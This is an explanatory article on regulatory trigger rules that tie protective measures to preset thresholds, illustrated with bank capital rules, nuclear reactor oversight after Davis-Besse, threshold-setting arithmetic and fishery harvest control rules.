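# Regulatory triggers: rules that fix in advance which protective measures follow which scientific findings

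## What a trigger rule is and where the idea comes from

A trigger rule states in advance which protective measure follows when evidence about a risk reaches a set point. Governments and companies write such rules when they expect to learn more about a danger later and don't want to argue about the response from scratch at that point. A fisheries agency may commit to cutting catches if its estimate of a fish stock drops below a set level, and a bank supervisor may have to step in if a bank's capital falls below a set share of its assets. Since 2023, developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted trigger rules called "if-then commitments", which require specific safeguards if a model has a specific capability. Legislators, including those in the European Union and California, have since written their own thresholds into law.

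### The five parts

Suppose a seaside town wants to keep swimmers out of water contaminated with sewage. It chooses an *indicator*, the number of faecal bacteria in 100 millilitres of seawater, and sets a *threshold*, say 500. When a laboratory report shows that the water has reached the threshold, the town's health officer signs a notice, which is the official *finding*. That finding triggers the *measure*, in which lifeguards raise a red flag and keep the beach closed until two samples in a row come back clean. The town also needs a *revision procedure*, because 500 may turn out to be the wrong threshold and bacteria the wrong indicator. Every third winter, the council compares the threshold with the local clinics' records of sick swimmers and decides whether to change it.

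A failure in any of these parts can make the others ineffective. If the laboratory needs a day to grow its culture, the flag goes up after that day's swimmers have left. A health officer may hesitate to sign in August, when the hotels are full, and a council short of money may let the winter review lapse.

The town could protect its swimmers in other ways. It could set a fixed standard, such as a ban on sewage discharges within a kilometre of the beach, which would apply every day regardless of the sample results. It could promise only a scheduled review of bathing water every three years, without committing to any particular result. Or it could let the health officer decide case by case, weighing the bacteria count, the weather and the complaints each morning.

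The precautionary principle is harder to separate from a trigger rule, because it concerns who bears the burden of proof while evidence is limited. In *Lessons of the Past*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (2016) compares three approaches. A permissive policy allows an innovation unless harm is clear, while a precautionary policy limits it unless health, security and the environment are clearly protected. Under the planned adaptive approach, regulators pay for research beforehand, begin with the most promising uses, observe them and correct course. A trigger rule can lean toward permission or precaution, depending largely on what it requires when data are missing. If the town's rule closes the beach when nobody has taken a sample, the rule is partly precautionary.

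### From ecology to policy analysis

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) trace the thinking behind such rules to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments and learn from them. In the 1970s, the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed this idea into a method called adaptive management. Forest and fishery managers often know little about what their actions will do. According to Gregory, in *Learning and Adaptive Management*, they should therefore design their actions as replicated, monitored experiments and compare the results of different treatments.

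*Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl 2014) names a 1978 volume edited by Holling as the seminal description of adaptive management and sets out a version of the cycle in eight steps: managers define the problem, set goals, establish a baseline, build models, choose actions, carry them out, monitor the results, and evaluate them before starting again. The paper contrasts this with ordinary American rulemaking, in which an agency must foresee every effect of a decision and defend it in public comment and in court, and then has strong reasons not to reopen it. *Regulation by Adaptive Management* (Ruhl 2005) had already argued that one-time commands suit smokestacks and discharge pipes better than farm runoff or invasive species, where there is no single source to regulate and nobody knows how the system would respond.

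Adaptive management does not go as far as a trigger rule, because a manager who learns that a stock is shrinking can still choose how to respond, or whether to respond at all. Craig and Ruhl stress that it gives an agency more discretion, since the agency makes more decisions and spreads them over time.

The commitment in a trigger rule comes from policy analysis. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) was written for three Dutch ministries planning the country's aviation infrastructure. It proposed that planners list the ways a policy might fail, separate what they must do now from what can wait, and attach "signposts" and "triggers" to contingency plans. It also proposed that they state the limits within which their analysis held, so that a breach would force a reassessment. Walker, Rahman and Cave presented the approach to a wider readership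 in *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001). They argued that a policy should perform acceptably across many plausible futures rather than best in the one forecasters think most likely, and that policymakers who plan for change at the outset don't need to improvise it repeatedly.

*Adapt or Perish* (Walker 2014) gives the fullest description. Signposts are the information that planners monitor, and triggers are the critical levels at which they take actions chosen beforehand. In the beach example, the signpost is the indicator, the trigger is the threshold and the action is the measure. Planners complete the studies, engineering design and financial groundwork for each action early, so that they are ready when needed. When a trigger occurs, planners may defend the basic plan, correct it or exploit an opportunity. If events have invalidated the plan's assumptions or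 goals, they reassess the whole plan, which corresponds to the revision procedure. Walker's scheme has no separate step in which an official signs a finding. The action follows when monitoring shows that a signpost has reached its critical level.

*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a later case study of coastal flooding in New Zealand, added a distinction between an early signal, the trigger (or decision point), and the level at which flooding does unacceptable harm. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to change course before that harm occurs.

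### Automatic and discretionary adaptation

A rule can adapt automatically or only when someone decides to change it. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, call the first kind of adaptation "intrinsic" and the second "planned", though *automatic* and *discretionary* are plainer names. Their example of automatic adaptation is the permit reserve of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market of north-eastern American states, which releases extra emission permits when the price reaches a set level. Their example of discretionary adaptation is the five-yearly review of American air quality standards, which change only if the regulator acts. Automatic adaptation is faster, but discretionary adaptation can respond to a broader range of developments, including ones nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

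Bennear and Wiener arrange the choice as a sequence of questions. If the balance of benefits and costs is unlikely to change much, an ordinary fixed rule is enough. If it is likely to change, the regulator should ask whether there are enough data to set thresholds now. If there are, automatic adaptation is suitable. Otherwise, the regulator has to take into account the politics of changing the rule, and discretionary adaptation is the option to consider.

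Most trigger rules combine the two. The path from indicator to measure is meant to be nearly automatic, although a person has to make the finding, while revision is discretionary. The question about data is demanding for a new technology. A regulator who must answer "no" can still set a threshold, but it will be a guess, and the rule will then depend much more on the revision procedure.

### How rarely governments plan to revise

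In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined how often American regulators plan in this way. They use the term *planned adaptation* only when regulators commit in advance to re-examining an existing policy and make a systematic effort to produce new facts for that review. The requirement for new facts excludes many cases, because an agency can easily schedule a review and learn nothing new before it takes place.

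The search found 32 federal initiatives. Nineteen were agency programmes in environment, health and safety, four were agency programmes in other fields, and nine applied across the government. The researchers first tested each initiative for authenticity, meaning that it had really taken place and had involved substantive changes to existing rules, beyond paperwork. More than half failed. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that an agency had kept any of them.

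Two kinds of case narrowly failed the second test, relevance. In some, agencies had changed or abolished rules without any concerted attempt to find out what the rules had achieved, which McCray and colleagues call "changing without learning". Oye gives the example of the Department of Transportation, which shelved dozens of regulations with no sign that anyone had first gathered evidence on their effects. Other programmes showed "learning without changing". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration produced a series of studies on how well its past safety rules had worked, but staff who were interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

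Five programmes passed:

- the reviews of national air quality standards;
- aviation safety, where the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration;
- the monitoring of medicines after approval, in what the survey calls a weak form;
- the periodic updating of recommended nutrient intakes for people;
- the similar updating of nutrient requirements for animals.

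Even these were uneven. Both nutrition programmes had lost steady funding and carried out reviews only when they could assemble sponsors.

The survey was informal, and the researchers expected further searching to turn up more cases. It also bears on only one of the five parts of a trigger rule, because each of the five programmes guarantees a review without fixing in advance what a given scientific result will lead to. The survey does show that promises of revision are easy to make and that few held up when checked. Later evidence is consistent with this. Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) still describes progress as slow, partly because the institutions that carry out the reviews do not fit the goals set for them.

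Agencies have respectable reasons for their reluctance. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules. A rule that may soon be relaxed is also hard to enforce fairly now, and a change of mind can look like weakness. In the cases the survey examined most closely, the push came from Congress, which imposed the air quality reviews and made the accident investigators independent. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. Leaving a rule officially open also keeps research on it worth funding. Once an agency presents a decision as final, its own scientists and outside funders have little reason to study whether it was right.

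### The case for and against deciding in advance

The clearest advantage of a trigger rule is speed. A town that has bought its flags and decided who raises them can close a beach within the hour. Oye's history of trans fats shows how long action can take without such a rule. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted these fats as safe in 1976, a large study of nurses linked them to heart disease in 1993, and the agency moved from labelling to a ban only between 2003 and 2013. Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year. It is far from certain, though, that officials writing a trigger rule in 1976 would have chosen to monitor heart disease.

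Advance commitment can also make agreement easier, because the parties bargain before they know who will lose. Mormann (2021), in *Beyond Algorithms*, argues that self-adjusting rules accommodate people with opposed beliefs about the future. A hotel owner who is sure the water is clean and a parent who is sure it is not can vote for the same rule, because each expects to be proved right. Mormann adds that the range of possible outcomes makes it harder for special interests to dominate the drafting. This seems right when all parties are equally unsure of the outcome, but not when a company knows its own emissions better than the regulator does. Oye also observes that firms fear adaptive rules will only tighten, which gives them a reason to resist from the start.

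A trigger rule also makes inaction harder to excuse. Once a threshold is public, officials can cite the rule when they act and have to explain why if they don't follow it. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), records Oye's remark that regulators often need a clearly defined trigger event before the public will accept reform.

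Economists study the same problem as one of time consistency, which is whether someone who makes a promise will still want to keep it when the time comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology whose effects become known partly through use and partly through the passage of time. In their model, an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology may scale up, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only time-consistent mechanism that does so. A regulator who chose any other mechanism with the same guarantee would later have reason to abandon it. The result comes from a single model, but it suggests that putting a commitment in writing is not enough to make a regulator keep it.

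*Environmental Regulation with Innovation and Learning* analyses a polluting firm that invests in cleaner equipment while the regulator is still learning how much damage the pollution does. If the regulator will use its discretion to update the policy later, the firm can gain by distorting its investment to influence the update, so a fixed rule works better when uncertainty is small. A trigger rule falls between discretion and a fixed rule, because the policy changes but follows a published path. A firm therefore has less to gain from trying to influence the regulator's judgement and more to gain from trying to influence the indicator.

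However, the drafters of a trigger rule are likely to misjudge the future. Walker warns that plans tuned to a most likely future can deteriorate quickly after small deviations from it. A trigger rule protects against being wrong about an indicator's value, but not against choosing the wrong indicator. A rule based on bacteria counts, for example, will not close the town's beach when toxic algae drift in. The conference report describes a comparable surprise in American fuel economy policy. In 2012 the government set targets through 2025, partly to shield drivers from rising fuel prices. By 2016 oil was far cheaper than expected, and the original calculation of costs and benefits was in doubt. A mid-term review was already scheduled, so the government at least had an occasion to reconsider the targets.

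People can also keep following a rule when it no longer serves its purpose. IRGC notes that regulators required extra metal in cast parts because nobody fully understood casting, and that the requirement remains even though engineers now do. Oye quotes a report on a more troubling case from the American surveillance programme for mad cow disease. Officials at the Department of Agriculture refused additional tests that their own laboratory scientists had recommended. They said that the approved test was the international gold standard and that further testing would undermine confidence in the department's protocols. When the additional tests were later run, several were positive.

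Walker's remedy is reassessment, which lets planners reopen a rule whose assumptions have failed. But anyone who dislikes a measure can claim, when it falls due, that the assumptions no longer hold. A rule that is too easy to reopen on such claims restores the discretion that its drafters set out to remove.

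## Choosing what to measure: indicators that move too late

A trigger rule can respond only to what its indicator shows. A good indicator moves early enough before the harm for the measure to work. It tracks the harm itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. The people restrained by the rule can't easily manipulate the indicator, and somebody is required to collect it.

Few quantities meet all four requirements. Heavy rain washes sewage out of drains, so a rain gauge would give a seaside town hours of warning. But the sea stays clean after most showers, and hotel owners would object to closing the beach for each one. A bacteria count settles whether the water is dirty, but the result takes a day. Clinic records showing that swimmers are falling ill are firmer evidence still, but they arrive last. Rainfall is a *leading* indicator, while clinic records are a *lagging* one,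 which moves only after the danger has grown. Early signals tend to be noisy and easy to dispute. Drafters like firm indicators because they stand up to challenge, even though they tend to be late.

The choice is harder still where the worst accidents are rare. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) points out that a regulator may learn little from trends in incident reports about whether its rules prevent catastrophes. The regulator has to measure something that comes before the accident, and it has few accidents to check that measure against.

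### Bank capital and the rules of 1991

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a trigger rule whose indicator is a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what would remain for the bank's owners after it had paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to.

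Three of the rule's ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. They differ in what they count as capital. Common equity is the narrowest definition, tier 1 is somewhat wider, and total capital also includes items such as some long-term debt. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all assets, whatever their risk. The table gives the main thresholds, as of June 2026, in the regulation of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The measures come from the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual.

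| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No payout that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Also limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% | No dividends; limits on growth; a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
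| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% | Also limits on executive pay, and one or more further steps such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of directors |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | – | Closure, as a rule within 90 days |

A bank must meet every ratio to count as well or adequately capitalized. It falls into the lowest category if its tangible equity (broadly, tier 1 capital plus some preferred stock) is 2 per cent of total assets or less. The original rules had no common equity ratio and set the tier 1 thresholds up to two percentage points lower.

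The finding requires very little judgement. Under the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the regulation that contains these thresholds, a bank counts as notified of its category on the day its quarterly financial report falls due. The regulator has more discretion over closing the bank. It can choose another course if the FDIC agrees and the two document why it is better, but that decision lapses after 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. An exception requires the heads of both agencies to certify that the bank is viable, and the bank must also meet tests such as positive net worth and improving earnings.

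### What happened in the financial crisis

Few banks failed in the rule's first fifteen years, so the crisis that began in 2007 was its first serious test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), an evaluation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed every insured bank from the start of 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of that period. Only 30 were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the list. The remaining 46 had dissolved, mostly through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund.

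A further 25 banks failed without falling below a threshold. Three of the four regulators told GAO that banks hit by a sudden shortage of cash early in the crisis often failed this way. Of the 270 failed banks that did fall below a threshold, 40 per cent were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they first did so, so the milder measures had no chance to work.

All 270 banks cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, against 29.1 per cent for banks that had failed without triggering the rule. After adjusting for the banks' condition before failure, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower for banks that went through the process, a difference that could have been due to chance. The fund fell from a balance of $50.7 billion in early 2007 to a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009.

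These figures show that the rule did little for banks once they had triggered it, but not how many banks stayed out of trouble because of it. FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, a benefit that would not appear in a comparison of failed banks. The officials who sell failed banks also valued the 90-day deadline, because it gave buyers time to examine the books and brought higher bids. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the crisis years made the rule look worse than it was. GAO replied that periods of distress are when such a rule matters most, which seems right for a rule meant to limit the cost of bank failures.

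### Why capital lags

A bank's capital falls only at the end of a chain of events. A builder misses a payment, then several more, and the bank classes the loan as nonperforming. Later the bank accepts that it won't recover the money and records a loss, which reduces its capital. Until then, its capital ratio includes money that it has in effect already lost.

In GAO's data, nonperforming loans at the end of 2007 made up 3.18 per cent of assets at the banks that would later fail, compared with 1 per cent at healthy ones. Yet the failing group's leverage ratio was 9.49 per cent, almost twice what a well-capitalized bank needed. A year later, its nonperforming loans had reached 8.66 per cent of assets, and its leverage ratio was still 6.35 per cent. These figures cover the whole group, and some individual banks had already fallen much further.

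In April 1991, months before the rule became law, GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a study of 72 banks, had already called capital a lagging indicator. GAO (2007) repeated the point in February 2007, just before the crisis, and also found that regulators had generally applied the rule as written.

The regulators also had earlier warnings of their own. They rate each bank on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to raise cash quickly) and sensitivity to market risk, and they keep watch lists. GAO checked 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within two years of failing. The median bank failed 631 days after it was listed. But no measure was attached to these leading indicators, and enforcement came much later. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before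 failure. That share fell to about 22 per cent for later failures.

### Would an earlier indicator have worked?

GAO built a statistical model to test whether ratios that researchers had identified in the 1990s would have given warning. Nonperforming loans were particularly informative. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between banks) raised the chance of failure within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. A similar increase in the concentration of a bank's loans in a few sectors raised it only to 3.7 per cent. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 per cent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks.

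That is an improvement on capital ratios, which missed those banks altogether, but early warning also brings false alarms. If the estimate is right, a regulator who intervenes at every bank with a 20 per cent risk will act against four banks that survive the year for each one that fails. GAO describes the same trade-off between intervening needlessly in healthy banks and failing to intervene in troubled ones. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harsh the measure is. A regulator could justify four unnecessary inspections to catch one failing bank, but not four unnecessary closures.

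Twenty-three of the 29 regulators, researchers and industry representatives who answered GAO's survey wanted to change the rule. They most favoured adjusting the thresholds for each bank's risks, raising all the thresholds, and adding a trigger based on something other than capital. GAO recommended that regulators consider all three options. Earlier efforts to use measures other than capital had been unsuccessful. In the 1990s regulators tried to build loan concentration into the capital measures but could not find a reliable enough metric. The 1991 law had also called for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1994.

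The regulators took the second option, raising the capital ratios in 2013, and set up a working group to consider the others. According to GAO, they had taken no further action on noncapital triggers as of June 2015. Higher thresholds trigger the response earlier, but it still depends on the same lagging indicator.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed within days of each other in March 2023. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 per cent, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature had a ratio of 10 per cent. The FDIC's early estimate of the cost to the insurance fund was $22.5 billion, according to the GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

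Both banks had grown very fast and relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, which depositors have good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, and its reported capital ratio did not count those losses while it held the securities. Examiners had raised concerns about liquidity and risk management at both banks since 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not completed it when the bank failed. At Signature, several recommendations on liquidity stayed unresolved from 2018 until the bank closed, and the FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the closure.

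GAO now asked Congress itself to require noncapital triggers. FDIC officials saw advantages in the idea, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not be the ones that matter in the next. That objection is fair for a trigger based on, say, commercial property loans, which were the trouble in 2008 but not at Silicon Valley Bank. It is weaker against broader measures such as GAO's concentration index, which GAO had designed for this reason to flag a bank that depends on any one sector. Detecting the trouble at a bank like Silicon Valley Bank would still have required a measure of liquidity.

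Congress had taken no action by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures for escalating concerns, according to GAO. A 2010 law had already required the Federal Reserve to set early intervention standards for large bank holding companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

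In the latest change to examiners' discretion, the OCC and FDIC adopted a joint rule in August 2026 defining "unsafe or unsound" practices, the legal ground for many enforcement actions. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the definition, in force since 2 November, covers imprudent practices that are likely to materially harm a bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, as well as some that have already done damage. The OCC (2026) said the rule would make examiners prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The rule could focus attention on the dangers that cause banks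 to fail. It could also make early action harder, because an examiner would now have to show how weaknesses such as poor stress tests and contingency plans, which many of the first warnings at Silicon Valley Bank concerned, threaten the bank's finances.

### Colours for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has combined two kinds of evidence in its reactor oversight process since 2000. Every quarter, plant operators report performance indicators such as emergency shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and leakage from the cooling system. NRC inspectors add findings about faults they discover. Each indicator and each finding receives a colour: green, white, yellow or red.

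For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much analysts estimate the fault raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything larger is red. The performance indicators have their own thresholds. The indicator for unplanned emergency shutdowns turns from green to white above three per 7,000 hours of operation, to yellow above six and to red above 25. The NRC based the threshold between green and white largely on what was normal across the industry, and used risk models for the higher thresholds where it could.

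A table called the action matrix then ties the colours to the NRC's response. In simplified form, it works like this:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | One yellow result, or three white in one area of safety | Broader inspection, including whether other problems share the cause |
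| 4 | One red result, several yellow, or repeated serious weakness | Inspection of the whole plant and its management, with possible orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The reactor may not operate |

This avoids some of the weaknesses of the banking rule. It covers many quantities, and the first response is only an inspection, so a false alarm does little harm.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

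In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when it tipped to one side. They found a cavity about the size of a football next to the nozzle. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the safety systems would have had to keep the core from overheating.

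The corrosion had gone on for years, but the plant's performance indicators were green. The reactor was not shutting down unexpectedly, and its safety equipment was available. One indicator compared the volume of leakage from the cooling system with the limit in the plant's licence. This leak was dangerous because of where it went, and its volume was far below the limit.

Workers had also seen boric acid deposits on the vessel head during several refuelling shutdowns, and by 2000 some were rust-coloured. From 1999 the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building clogged so often that staff had to change them every few days. After inspectors found serious nozzle cracks at another plant, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 about their own nozzles. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of that year, then agreed to let it run until mid-February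 2002. The NRC gave the damaged head a red finding in 2003, more than a year after workers found the hole.

### Late, or looking at the wrong thing

The failed banks and the corroded reactor both looked healthy on paper, but for different reasons. At most of the banks, capital was the right thing to measure, but it fell too late. Because it did eventually fall, a stricter threshold would have triggered action earlier, though perhaps not by much, because the failing group's leverage ratio was still above 6 per cent at the end of 2008, when the threshold for undercapitalization was 4 per cent.

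No threshold for emergency shutdowns would have helped at Davis-Besse, because their number was unrelated to the state of the vessel head and would have stayed low until the lining gave way. Halving the permitted number would only have sent inspectors to other plants. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio had both problems. It did not yet reflect the fall in the value of the bank's securities, and it does not measure how quickly depositors can withdraw their money.

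When a rule fails to trigger, its drafters need to know whether the indicator was moving toward the threshold. If it was, they can adjust the threshold so that it is reached sooner, or measure something that changes earlier in the same chain of events, and accept more false alarms. Otherwise, they have to measure something else or send people to look.

An internal NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the agency, the operator and the industry had failed to follow up what they already knew about leaks and corrosion. In February 2003 the NRC ordered operators to rank their vessel heads by a measure of time spent at high temperature, which drives this kind of cracking. Reactors in the highest group had to inspect the bare metal and test the nozzles at every refuelling shutdown. That order was a trigger rule with a leading indicator, since time at temperature accumulates before any crack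 appears. In 2006 the NRC also required inspectors looking for the causes of a fault to consider safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first.

The reactor oversight process is being revised again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within eighteen months, and to revise the oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. Inspections at plants with green indicators are an obvious place to look for savings. Davis-Besse's indicators were green, and only an inspection of the vessel head could have revealed the cavity.

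## Setting the threshold: lead time, error and cost

Once drafters have an indicator, they have to decide at what value the rule applies. The indicator must reach this threshold before harm begins, because people need time to notice that it has been reached, agree on a response and carry it out, and the danger keeps growing in the meantime. The total time these steps take is the rule's *lead time*. The drafters also have to allow for measurement errors and weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed one.

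### Mussels in an intake pipe

Suppose the seaside town also draws water through a pipe on the seabed, and an invasive mussel has reached the bay. At a density of 100 mussels per square metre the pipe will clog, and the density doubles every six months. Divers need two months to survey the seabed, the council needs three months to decide, and a contractor needs seven months to make and fit protective screens. The lead time is therefore twelve months, during which the density doubles twice. To have the screens in place by the time the density reaches 100, the town has to set its threshold at 25.

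In general, if harm begins at a level H, the indicator grows at a steady rate g and the lead time is L, then the threshold T can be no higher than

T = H · exp(−gL)

Here exp is the exponential function, and g is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, or about 0.116 per month for the mussels.

The town can raise its threshold by having the screens made in advance. If it then needs only one month to fit them, the lead time falls to six months and the threshold rises to 50. The council gains half a year in which the mussels might die back, but it may never use the screens it has paid for. For an indicator that falls toward danger, such as the size of a fish stock, the minus sign becomes a plus and the threshold lies above H. If an indicator rises in a straight line, drafters can subtract from H the rise expected during the lead time.

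The calculation so far assumes that the divers count perfectly. Suppose instead that their estimates scatter around the true density with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two thirds fall within 5 of it. With a threshold of 25, half of all surveys taken when the true density is 25 will come out too low to raise the alarm. For 95 per cent of surveys to raise it at that density, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations lower, at about 17. The alarm will then typically come when the true density is also about 17, nearly three and a half months earlier than the lead time requires.

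Better measurement recovers some of that time. If four teams of divers surveyed independently and the town averaged their results, the standard deviation would halve. The threshold could then rise to about 21, and the typical alarm would come only a month and a half early. Averaging one team's successive surveys would also reduce the scatter, but the average of a growing quantity lags its current value, which lengthens the lead time.

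None of this tells the town whether the screens are worth fitting, because some invasions die out on their own. Suppose the screens cost $1 million and a blocked pipe costs $20 million. If the town fits the screens and the mussels would have died out anyway, it has wasted $1 million, the cost of a false alarm, or C_F. If it does nothing and the pipe clogs, it is $19 million worse off than if it had acted, which is the cost of a miss, or C_M. Let p be the probability that the mussels will block the pipe. Acting then carries an expected loss of (1 − p) · C_F, and waiting carries one of p · C_M. The town should act when waiting is the more expensive choice, which happens when

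p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

With costs of 1 and 19, the town should act once the probability of a blocked pipe exceeds 5 per cent.

This figure is the chance of harm given what the town knows, whereas the 95 per cent in the measurement step is the chance of an alarm if the density has really reached 25. A council that refuses to act until it is 95 per cent sure of a blocked pipe behaves as if a false alarm cost nineteen times as much as a miss. By the same formula, intervening at a bank with a 20 per cent chance of failing makes sense if a missed failure costs more than four times as much as a needless intervention.

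The formula assumes that the measure is fully effective and that the town must act now or not at all. If the screens would prevent only half of all blockages, the town should act only when the risk reaches 10 per cent. If the lead time allows another survey, waiting for its result may be better than acting at once.

### Fishing less as the stock shrinks

Fisheries routinely use such thresholds. A *harvest control rule* sets how much fishing is allowed based on the estimated size of the stock. *AMPLE*, a paper on training software for fishery managers, explains that managers and fishing interests agree on the data, the estimation method and the rule as a package.

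The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which advises on fisheries off the American west coast, has accepted a version called the 40-10 rule. Benson, Cooper and Carruthers (2016) use a simplified form in *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries*. When the stock is above 40 per cent of its unfished size, the fleet may fish at the full rate, which is the share of the stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. Below 10 per cent, all fishing stops. Between the two, the permitted rate rises in a straight line from zero to the full rate. At 25 per cent, the midpoint, the fleet may fish at half the full rate. Because this lower rate applies to a smaller stock, the catch is less than a third of what the rule would allow at 40 per cent.

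The slope makes the rule less sensitive to measurement error. If the stock is at 25 per cent and scientists estimate 30, the fleet will fish at two thirds of the full rate instead of half. Under an on-off rule with a threshold between those two figures, the same mistake would open a fishery that should be closed.

American law on overfished stocks has an abrupt cutoff of this sort. If a stock could recover within ten years without any fishing, the deadline for its recovery is ten years. If it could not, the deadline is its minimum recovery time plus the length of one generation. A stock that needs nine years may therefore face a near-total fishing ban, while one that needs eleven gets a longer deadline that probably allows some fishing.

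Scientists can test a harvest control rule before anyone adopts it through management strategy evaluation. They build a computer model of a fish population whose true size is hidden from the simulated managers. The managers receive imperfect data, estimate the stock and apply the rule. The fleet catches more or less than it should, the population responds, and the cycle starts again. Scientists repeat the simulation hundreds of times with different random errors to see how well a threshold works under both delay and faulty measurement.

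Benson and colleagues modelled six types of fish, from mackerel to rockfish, whose stocks had been reduced by fifty years of simulated fishing to between 6 and 12 per cent of their unfished size. They ran each rule 300 times for each type, for 90 simulated years. Depending on the type, the 40-10 rule rebuilt the stock at least as fast as the existing American approach in 78 to 98 per cent of runs. The existing approach was at least as fast as the 40-10 rule in only 36 to 58 per cent, with ties counted for both. A flat limit of three quarters of the full rate did much worse for some species. For sole, it was at least as fast as the existing approach in only 14 per cent of runs.

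The 40-10 rule achieved this by closing the fishery at very low stock sizes and reopening it gradually. Catches were smaller in the first ten years but comparable over forty. The general pattern held when the simulated scientists overestimated the stock's productivity, and when the simulation included a second fleet that tended to exceed its limits.

Simulations contain only the errors their builders think of, so evidence from real fisheries matters too, though it is less clear. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013), in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, compared stocks of bottom-living fish off Alaska, British Columbia and the American west coast. Harvest control rules with an estimated lower limit made little overall difference to the state of the stocks, but stocks without such rules were more likely to be fished above their target rates.

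The weak result may partly reflect how cautious these fisheries already were. Fleets were catching fish at only 40 per cent of the target rate on average, which left little overfishing for a rule to prevent. The rules were also not assigned at random, and managers on the American west coast generally adopted them after some stocks had collapsed. Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that various methods can work as long as managers set scientific quotas and enforce them. Recent worldwide analyses suggest that scientifically assessed stocks have on average reached their targets, but Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) point out in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that this result depends on how analysts average over very different stocks.

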